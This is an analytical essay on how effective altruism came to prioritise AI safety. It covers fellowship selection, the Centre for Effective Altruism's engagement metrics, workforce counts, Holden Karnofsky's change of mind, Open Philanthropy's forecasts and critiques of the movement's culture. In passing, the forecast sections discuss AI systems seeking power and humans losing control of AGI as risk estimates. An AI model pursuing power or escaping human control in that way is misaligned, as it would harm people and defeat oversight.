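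Research fellowships are far more selective. MATS, the former Stanford side project, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, or 5.7%. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a language model first screened out the roughly one in ten applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest, and 804 went through to the mentors, who ranked 189. For laboratory-style research, the largest track, half the score was for research skill, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. That formula did not include loyalty to effective altruism, although applicants did have to describe their motivation.

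MATS now runs three cohorts a year. In autumn 2026 fellows received $5,000 a month for ten weeks, $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing, meals and travel, according to MATS (2026). Their mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits, so a fellow could meet a future employer during the programme. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship and reports that more than 40% of the first cohort later joined the company full time.

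Studies of former fellows suggest that around 80% stay in AI safety, but this figure is uncertain. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers the careers of more than 600 former fellows, and its compiler, Chris Clay, judged by eye who counted as working in the field. Over 10% of these fellows had done another fellowship, so the 2,300 places expected in 2026 will go to fewer than 2,300 people.

The courses and fellowships also produce an uneven mix of skills. One policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but when its organisers advertised for somebody to help run it, only a few qualified people applied. Other employers similarly complain to 80,000 Hours that they find many would-be researchers but few managers or organisers.

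### What the organisations count

While 80,000 Hours was narrowing its focus, the Centre for Effective Altruism committed itself to a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting a general way of choosing causes instead of a single cause. Its leaders had other options when they appointed a new chief executive, but in *Stewardship*, their strategy for 2025 and 2026, they rejected winding the organisation down, breaking it up or renaming it, and made growth a central aim. The Centre's staff rose from 42 to 66 during 2025, according to Zach and Oscar.

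The Centre measures growth by sorting people into tiers based on what they did that year. Clicking a newsletter link counts as exploring, finishing an introductory fellowship counts as active involvement, and attending EA Global counts as "committing to impact". The top tier is for people who used a programme in the previous three years and now have a job the Centre classes as high-impact. The Centre checks these jobs on LinkedIn.

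| Tier | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing to impact | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| In a high-impact job | 2,250 | 2,700 |

The Centre had aimed for growth of 7.5–10% and exceeded that in every tier, while its like-for-like spending rose only 0.4%. It is aiming for 10–15% in 2026 and plans more ambitious targets from 2027.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers measure how many people take part and where they work, but not how many careers the Centre changed. About 30% of the growth in the top tier came from professionals who already had such jobs when they first used a programme.

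The measures reward commitment. A student who finishes the course, attends EA Global and joins an approved employer is counted three times. A student who studies the same arguments carefully, finds them weak and leaves adds nothing to the count after the course, even if they reasoned better. The Centre does take precautions. It says it kept its admissions bar for EA Global and held off advertising an opportunities board that wasn't ready, although more visitors would have helped it meet its targets.

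Leaders of the movement value committed recruits very highly. In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a meeting of senior figures. On average, they said the community would need about $2 million to make up for missing out on one typical junior recruit, and $7.3 million for a senior one. They also judged one highly engaged member to be worth about 10,000 people who had read something like a long article about the movement. Individual valuations of recruits differed by a factor of 100 or more, and some respondents found the questions too hard, so the exact figures mean little. But someone who thought a recruit was worth even a tenth of these amounts would still have good reason to spend heavily on a few promising students.

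Correcting for what would have happened anyway can greatly reduce a result. EA Netherlands, a national group, reported that people at its conference made 57 pledges worth about $2.9 million over their lifetimes. After this adjustment, the group credited the conference with $436,000, or 15% of that. 80,000 Hours has tried to estimate the career changes it causes, but has put little weight on the results. It also tracks how long people spend on its material and how often they click on job adverts, which are easier to measure.

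The best evidence that programmes redirect careers comes from a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, which asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers. It didn't suggest any answers. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named EA Global or EAGx. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing came next, at 11%, while only 2% named MATS, which was then new.

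To evaluate its own grants, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who had entered the field or looked likely to, so it heard little from students who took the same courses and chose other careers. People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. The survey makes it hard to believe that the programmes had no effect on careers, but it can't show whether they changed beliefs or gave people who were already worried a way to act.

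### The size of the AI safety workforce

Only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017. The newest count, McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, puts the number at about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, and the number of people in policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500.

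McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the full-time staff of each, mostly from its website. This method both overcounts and undercounts. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A researcher at a Cambridge institute said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on advanced AI. Some of the growth in policy staff may also come from listing more organisations, since those that already existed in 2022 employ about 290 of the 489 people on the list.

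The larger error is probably an undercount. A commenter who does technical safety research at a university pointed out that many academics work on AI safety without belonging to a safety organisation. BlueDot also says that nearly 1,000 of its former students have full-time jobs in AI safety. If McAleese's count of 1,100 were right, almost everyone in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. The field is therefore probably larger, unless BlueDot defines a job in AI safety much more loosely than McAleese does.

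Nobody has counted how many of these people entered without help from effective altruism. In the 2023 survey, 40% named no programme that Bergal's team was funding, though some of them named writers from the movement. Open Philanthropy had chosen people close to its own work, so the share is probably higher in the wider field.

Most new academic research on AI safety now also seems to come from people whom the movement neither employs nor funds. The three leading machine-learning conferences accepted nine papers on AI safety in 2019, and five had links to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, the two conferences held by mid-year accepted 999 such papers. Of the 954 with full text available, 150 (about 16%) had such a link. The search will have missed some links, and some of the other authors may have taken a course or read 80,000 Hours. The movement's influence is probably much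 stronger in the specialist nonprofits, which recruit heavily from its fellowships.

Many of the movement's leaders want AI safety to become more independent of effective altruism. The leaders Rethink Priorities surveyed agreed strongly that the field should include many more people who are not into effective altruism. They also favoured separate student groups for the two subjects at top universities, and thought that most outreach about AI should leave effective altruism out. Penn will have two groups, but so far the same student is organising both.

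## The view that arguments and events changed members' minds

Members who defend the persuasion account say they joined effective altruism for its method of comparing problems, applied it to AI and accepted a conclusion that many of them found strange or unwelcome. AI then improved faster than most forecasters had expected, and these members take that as a sign that they reasoned well. Concern about AI could also have spread through courses, conferences and salaries, without many people weighing the arguments.

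The best-documented case is Holden Karnofsky, who publicly rejected the leading AI risk charity in 2012 and by 2016 was running the movement's largest programme of AI grants. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called this change of mind a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund work on AI risk.

### What Karnofsky rejected in 2012

Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007, from people in the circle around Yudkowsky, and never thought the subject ridiculous. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but he did not think the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was a good place to donate. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it, and in 2012 Karnofsky gave three main objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

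The institute expected someone to build a machine far more intelligent than people, and expected the machine to reshape the world to suit whatever goal it had. The institute thought almost any goal would be fatal to humanity unless the designers had taken extraordinary care, so it wanted to work out a theory of "Friendly" goals beforehand.

Karnofsky objected that a machine with a supposedly Friendly goal would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the proof of its safety. He argued that the proof might contain a mistake or use a wrong definition of safety, or the machine might misunderstand the world. Cryptographers still make such errors after decades of practice, and by the institute's own reasoning one small error could cause a disaster.

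He also thought the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it. Nearly all software worked as a tool or could easily be made to, so Karnofsky expected very advanced AI to work that way too. He thought such a tool would be much safer than an agent and could help people study how to build a safe agent. In his view, the institute might be increasing the danger by encouraging work on agents.

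Karnofsky's last main objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen, including a sudden jump from ordinary software to a machine better than people at everything. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would keep improving until the world had changed so much that any theory written in 2012 would be obsolete. He saw an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

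Karnofsky also had doubts about the institute itself. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and its staff seemed to believe, on little evidence, that they were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. He rejected that argument and noted that the institute's most prominent figures did too. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were correct or that the institute had not clearly answered them.

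### What had changed by 2016

Karnofsky gives his full account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). Most of it concerns why so few AI experts shared the institute's worry. In 2012 he had assumed that they knew of strong counterarguments, perhaps based on the difference between tools and agents, and had not bothered to spell them out. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

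The biggest change followed the publication of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, found its message very similar to the institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the book received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico then convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He also decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

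This is good evidence for the persuasion account, because Karnofsky made a prediction, saw it fail and revised his view. But he had mostly learned that AI researchers had not thought much about the danger, which removes a reason for doubting it without showing that it is real.

Karnofsky also learned more about the technology. He came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. He also became less confident that people would be able to see how such systems reached their decisions. AI companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks on their own, which supports his view on agents.

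Reading history made him more open to speculative work. He had believed that people rarely achieve much without quick feedback on what they try. Then he read about philanthropists, scientists and thinkers who had reached correct conclusions through reasoning alone. One was Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who argued for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery.

The remaining causes are closer to the institutional account. As Karnofsky came to respect the effective altruism community, he became more inclined to believe that its members had thought their arguments through carefully. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute and introduced him to many of the community's views. Karnofsky calls his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He also resolved to put more weight on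 arguments that were getting significant attention from the relevant people in the movement. That comes close to deference, although he still meant to investigate such arguments thoroughly before acting on them.

The 2016 account barely addresses two of the old objections, that a flawed Friendly design would be dangerous and that a sudden jump was unlikely. By then Karnofsky's case no longer depended on the institute's scenario. In Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he wrote about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such a change could happen in many ways, with or without a single superintelligent machine. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

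### "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad"

Karnofsky admitted that this 10% rested on many undocumented conversations, so he could not expect to convince outsiders. Open Philanthropy later created a "worldview investigations" team to examine and publish the beliefs behind its choice of causes. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined in 2019 and eventually led the team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls an early summary of the team's investigations: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team's main reports covered the following claims.

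- AI soon: Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Tom Davidson used a much simpler method, based mainly on how long researchers had already been trying, and got 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.
- AI fast: Davidson modelled what would happen once AI began to speed up AI research. Adding this effect to Cotra's model brought the median forward by about ten years, to 2043.
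- AI big: Davidson and David Roodman studied whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, which Davidson defined as roughly 30% a year.
- AI bad: Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

Cotra's report was the most influential of these. It compared the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI with the amount a developer could afford in each future year. Nobody knew how much would be needed, so Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The table gives Cotra's median estimates, as quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025).

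| Anchor | Basis of the guess | Operations needed with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from tasks lasting seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Genome | A network about as large as the human genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that learns from longer tasks | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> |
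| Long horizon | A brain-like network that learns from very long tasks | 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since they first evolved | 10<sup>41</sup> |

Cotra assumed that better methods would halve these requirements every two to three and a half years, while cheaper chips and larger budgets would increase how much computing power developers could buy. The forecast date is when developers can afford the required amount. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the resulting probabilities as 18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. More conservative assumptions moved the median to 2090, and more aggressive ones moved it to 2040.

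### How the forecast has held up

AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so the forecast of 2050 could still be right. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post expected transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, around 2045. Most of the evidence since 2020 suggests an earlier date.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces most of the error to one number. Cotra expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she thought progress on transformative AI would be harder, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Together with smaller errors,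 this led her to forecast that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase would take about 22 years at the forecast rate and under 12 at the actual one. When another analyst, John Crox, put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model, its forecast date moved to 2030.

Alexander thinks the anchors themselves have held up well. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, arguing that the computation needed was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Recent figures partly support the critic. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If methods have become three times as efficient each year, training those models with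 2020 methods would have taken at most 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, which is more than the lowest anchor but less than a hundredth of the next one. If models only slightly stronger than these prove transformative, most of the anchors were far too high.

Ajeya Cotra now works at METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR puts that length at up to 27 hours for public models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra wrote that the forecasts she had made for the year in January already felt "much too conservative".

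Other forecasters also now expect advanced AI sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, moved one of his median forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast is for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%. He later wrote, in reply to Yudkowsky, that he thought it more likely than not by about 2031.

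### Ordinary members

Most members changed their minds without writing a long account of it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that he had been sceptical when AI became one of the movement's major causes. In the report, published by eNCA, he called it "even a little bit off-putting" but said "I was totally wrong about it". He credited the movement's pioneers with getting anyone to take the issue seriously. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving and Hazem Hassan at Penn also came to AI from other causes.

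Selection alone does not easily explain people like these, because they did not join out of worry about AI. Their stories are weaker evidence against institutional influence, since a person who hears an argument from admired friends may remember only the argument. AFP also met Brandes at an EA Global conference, where it was unlikely to meet anyone who had left the movement because the focus on AI put them off.

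### Friends as advisers

Karnofsky relied heavily on people he already knew. The technical advisers he consulted most about when transformative AI might arrive were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. In 2016 he called them "close friends" he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei now runs Anthropic, where Karnofsky works, and Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Muehlhauser, who had led the institute that Karnofsky criticised, reviewed expert surveys and past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers were unrepresentative. He thought an outsider could check their judgement only by becoming an expert or by building equally trusting relationships with experts.

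In Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky listed being in an "echo chamber" among the risks of prioritising AI. To reduce this risk, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Most seemed broadly supportive, and fewer were strong sceptics than Karnofsky had expected.

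These conversations were a sensible but limited check. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the question, and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Some of the researchers may also have been more polite because they were speaking to a foundation about to spend money in their field.

### A funder that studies its own premises

The worldview investigations are open to a similar suspicion, because Open Philanthropy paid the people who tested its reasons for funding AI safety. In his summary of the evidence, Cold Takes' *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*, Karnofsky discloses that many of the reports he cites are Open Philanthropy's own and that he was its co-chief executive at the time.

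The team responded by publishing its reasoning in detail, following the example of GiveWell's public analysis of bed nets. According to Carlsmith, it wanted the argument to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff could follow it and either accept it or point out the mistake. Outside experts reviewed drafts, and one commenter recalls that they included Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks the danger is much greater than Carlsmith does. This openness was useful to critics, who could find the weak estimate in Cotra's model because she had published it along with her doubts about it.

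Cotra's main error made AI seem further away than it was, whereas a funder looking for reasons to spend more on AI would presumably have welcomed alarming results. Yudkowsky makes the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy's beliefs were much too calm and that these beliefs determined its funding. He says its staff told him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's estimates were representative of the views that would determine whether MIRI got money. He also thinks Carlsmith reached 5% through a fallacy. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, so being slightly too doubtful at each step would make the total far too low. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, but at 80% each they give 26%.

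Yudkowsky's complaint is a version of the institutional account. He believes that researchers gave a respectable funder the moderate views it wanted to hear, and he cites the funder's prizes for essays that might change its mind as further evidence.

Several people who had worked at or with Open Philanthropy replied. One agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarized the foundation's beliefs around 2020. But Karnofsky said that a 10–50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had seemed reason enough for urgency. From 2016 to 2022 he had spent significant time on what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. Another commenter thought the foundation spent most of its AI safety money on work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than its median estimates implied.

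The replies contain evidence both for and against influence. A researcher whose centre had received money from Open Philanthropy recalled asking an employee for an opinion, which the employee refused to give in case grantees changed their views to match. The same researcher said some communities had deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, though more because of its reputation for good thinking than its money. Another person remembered a private talk in 2018 by people close to the foundation. The speakers took seriously the possibility that AI would arrive soon, but they insisted on confidentiality because they feared that saying so publicly would draw others into AI without making them more careful. The published reports therefore did not show everything people close to the foundation believed.

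The insiders predicted the pace of AI better than at least one group of outsiders. In 2022, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million by 2030. According to a commenter, Cotra's report had predicted $1 billion training runs by 2025. Alexander thinks its spending forecast was pretty close.

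Being right about how fast AI would advance does not establish that it will cause a catastrophe. The researcher from the funded centre still thought a 10% chance of ruin looked reasonable in December 2025, because there had been little empirical evidence either way. Karnofsky now expects transformative AI decades earlier than he did in 2021, but in the same discussion he said he would lower the top of his range for the chance of disaster, perhaps to around 50%.

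## The view that the institutions shaped members' beliefs

A member can find the arguments about AI convincing and still believe them largely because of the movement's institutions. Even honest funders, course organisers and career advisers influence which arguments newcomers hear, who presents them and what someone risks by disagreeing.

The institutions could have shaped members' beliefs through dependence on a few funders, deference to respected insiders, friendships and status, and careers that become hard to leave. A small academic literature describes the movement's culture, and several insiders have written about what it was like to go against it.

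### Three academic studies

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treat AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share beliefs, methods and standards of evidence and supply expertise to others. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examines how the community develops its ideas through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruitment and research sustain each other. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, chooses a career because of its discussions, and ends up building language models at a company while reading safety papers on the community's forums.

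Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022. At the time, Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to boost a group Ahmed knew from Berkeley as tight-knit but outside the mainstream.

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares the movement's work on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. For the AI case, Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism and neighbouring circles between 2016 and 2021, and the paper adds 15 more interviews. In all three fields, members claimed the right to overrule or bypass established experts. One interviewee said that "everybody is self-taught" among the people who first promoted the movement's causes.

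Health researchers can correct amateurs more easily than AI researchers can. Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of the value of deworming pills in 2012, after people found errors in the figures behind it. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe that way, so people could go on believing a mistaken one for much longer, especially if they mostly talk to each other.

Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) makes the most accusatory case of the three. Gleiberman spent four years reading the movement's online spaces without taking part, and analysed 4,836 public texts, including posts from three forums, archived web pages and financial records. Gleiberman argues that the movement's public message is about donating to the global poor, while its committed core has cared about AI and existential risk from the start. In this account, the public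 message gives the movement credibility and attracts recruits, and a "funnel" then leads some of them to the core.

The texts show that the movement's core has long been interested in AI. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that new members usually began with poverty or animals and then "hear, take seriously, and often are convinced by the arguments" about existential risk. But the texts are weaker evidence of concealment, since the movement had published them. Gleiberman also quotes leaders complaining in public that outsiders wrongly thought effective altruism was only about poverty, which they would have had little reason to do if the confusion was useful. A companion paper, *Effective Altruism: Doing Transhumanism Better*, goes further, calling the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to change human nature.

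### Dependence on a few funders

When one couple supplies most of a field's philanthropic money, people who depend on that money have reason to fear offending anyone close to the couple. Zoe Cremer, then a student at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, encountered this fear in 2021 when they circulated drafts of a paper called "Democratising Risk". The paper criticised the methods of existential risk research. It also argued that a fair political process should decide which risks are worth taking, because people reasonably disagree about them.

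More than 20 people reviewed the drafts, and the authors had chosen about half of these reviewers because they were likely to disagree. Cremer recalls in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that some members urged the authors not to publish, because the paper might cost their institutes vital donations and even force them to close. One complaint was that the paper wasn't "loving enough". About a dozen members thanked Cremer privately for speaking up, and one admitted being too cowardly to do so in public.

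Cremer and Kemp published anyway, and said they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. MacAskill replied that it pained him to hear what had happened, and offered to fund or otherwise support critical work. His offer is evidence of openness, but it may not have reassured everybody. A researcher who expects to lose a grant for criticizing a funder may keep quiet even if the funder would have paid, so the pressure can exist without any funder applying it. The effect is hard to test because criticism that nobody wrote leaves no record.

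Some recipients paid little attention to where their money came from. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. They thought of the money as just another grant.

Outside the movement, by contrast, financial pressure used to discourage work on AI safety. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that working on it would mean losing funding and supporting fewer students. At least in the field's early years, academics who chose the subject anyway probably gave up funding because of their beliefs.

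### Deference to respected insiders

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whose judgement they trusted most on when advanced AI would arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that the two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Open Philanthropy had published two years earlier. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together as an Open Philanthropy cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions.

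The respondents were volunteers and may not have been typical. They also had to decide for themselves how much checking makes an opinion independent rather than deferential, and some may have overstated their independence because forum users admire it. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* describes how people can do this without being dishonest. Someone hears technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away and believes they have weighed those reasons, when they have really just trusted the speaker. Sam Clarke, who wrote up the survey, replied that he had done this "loads".

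A simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of agreement. Suppose *n* people estimate a risk, their errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between people's judgments is 0.1, a thousand people provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and if it is 0.5, about as much as two. Nobody has measured the correlation among effective altruists, but even a low one would make a large consensus much less informative than it looks.

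Deference does not always make people more alarmed. Cotra's forecast now looks too late, so members who adopted it were probably too relaxed about timing. Members also do not always follow their leaders. An Open Philanthropy researcher told Taillandier and colleagues that the leadership's growing interest in existential risk had created some tension and might seem out of touch to the rest of the community.

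In Cremer's account, many members were bright but inexperienced, and they deferred because voicing a doubt might have revealed that they hadn't understood the argument. They found it easier to assume that the movement's best minds had worked out the details.

### Friendships and status

Cremer argues that members compete to be the best at doing good, and that the winners then help decide what counts as good. She says people gained status in the early years by paying for mosquito nets, and later by writing machine-learning papers at large AI companies.

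Her most concrete evidence is a draft document from the Centre for Effective Altruism that was leaked to her in 2019. It proposed scoring attendees of the movement's conferences on their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. The criteria included integrity, strategic judgement, intelligence and being "value-aligned". Candidates earned points for IQ only if it was above 120. Work on poverty or climate change scored low, while work on AI or for the movement's own organisations scored highest.

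The person behind the scheme told Cremer that the Centre had eventually dropped it. The draft shows that some staff saw people who worked on AI as more valuable, but not that anyone came to fear AI to please those staff. If the Centre had used such scores to decide whom to cultivate, it would also have selected people who already worked on AI, without changing their beliefs.

"Doing EA Better", a long anonymous essay published in January 2023 by about ten members, most of whom worked on existential risk, also criticizes the term "value-aligned". It says the term sounds like it means wanting to do the most good, but in practice means accepting longtermism, utilitarianism, the rationalist style of reasoning, the standard method of comparing causes, and a particular approach to existential risk. A person could want to do the most good and reject nearly all of these. If funders and employers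 look for value-alignment, as the essay says they do, they may be rewarding people for holding these views when they mean to reward commitment to doing good.

The essay also distinguishes shallow criticism from deep criticism. The authors say the movement welcomes technical corrections in its own vocabulary but resists criticism that is political, targets prominent figures or suggests that something fundamental is wrong. They cite an entry in a contest for criticisms of the movement. It warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, and its author used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career. The entry won nothing, and FTX collapsed soon afterwards.

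Others dispute this. A member who had published a critique of GiveWell called the movement unusually open to criticism and asked which critics, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered serious consequences. That question is hard for anonymous authors to answer, and readers cannot check their accounts.

Friendships are easier to document. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that almost every AI safety researcher in the San Francisco area has close friends, colleagues or romantic partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky's friends and advisers fit the same pattern.

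However, social ties can hold a group together without producing agreement. Ahmed kept meeting people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they did not accept all the ideas but really liked the community.

### Careers that become costly to leave

The movement often approaches people before they have settled on a career. In 2018, when Cremer was in the last year of a biology degree, a senior member suggested that she move across the Atlantic to trade cryptocurrency for the movement's causes. She agreed to an interview in Oxford, where she met Bankman-Fried. A central figure in the movement had picked the candidates, all of them effective altruists.

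Someone who accepts such an offer may later get their income, friends and reputation from one community. "Doing EA Better" gave this as a reason for its authors' anonymity. Most of them had insecure, grant-funded jobs or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They feared that word of their heretical views would spread from one funder to the next.

Leaving can also bring criticism. Three people left a forecasting organisation for work that one member thought would speed up AI. That member said the three had badly damaged trust within the community, and asked how a funder should now view their former employer.

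This mechanism has the least evidence of the four. People who keep quiet about their doubts to protect their careers do not necessarily stop having them, and the published accounts come from people who did speak up. Leaving is also much harder for some people than for others. A machine-learning researcher who loses faith in AI safety can find well-paid work elsewhere, but a community organiser or grantmaker has fewer alternatives.

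### Whether the culture caused the belief

Even if all of this is true, the persuasion account could still explain most members' views. A description of a culture cannot show what its members would have believed without it. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe the AI safety community in depth and left out neighbouring communities, so they have no comparison group. Gleiberman avoided interviews because the Centre advises members on how to talk to journalists and researchers, and expected public discussions to be more candid. But people rarely explain in forum posts why they first came to believe something.

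Interviews give more direct evidence of why members changed their views, though they depend on memory. One graduate student told Taillandier and colleagues that he had at first rejected the movement's arguments about AI because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking more about the moral importance of future people. The movement probably supplied the arguments that persuaded him, but nothing in his account suggests that he simply deferred to it.

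Funding may at most have helped the concern spread, but it cannot explain how the concern began. In 2012, MacAskill was already describing how members came to worry about existential risk, three years before Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety.

Members also have not simply followed the largest budgets. Global health received more money than AI until 2024, yet many members moved towards AI. Animal welfare gained support in the movement with far less money than either. A defender of the institutional account can reply that money for global health mostly buys nets and medicine, while money for AI safety pays for members' fellowships, conferences and salaries. That reply is reasonable, but it does not explain why animal welfare gained support. Moral argument, or the influence of friends who had given up meat, explains that better.

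An introductory course with more applicants than places could test this properly and fairly cheaply. It could fill some places by lottery and, a year later, ask everyone who entered the lottery how they ranked AI among causes. A difference between those admitted and those turned away would show that the course had changed beliefs. Organisers would still have to find out whether the arguments or the other people on the course had caused the change, perhaps by having some groups read the strongest sceptics as well.

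### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders offered large sums to anyone who could change their views on AI. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined enough. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Beckstead published his own probabilities, and the fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of them to a set threshold.

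| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

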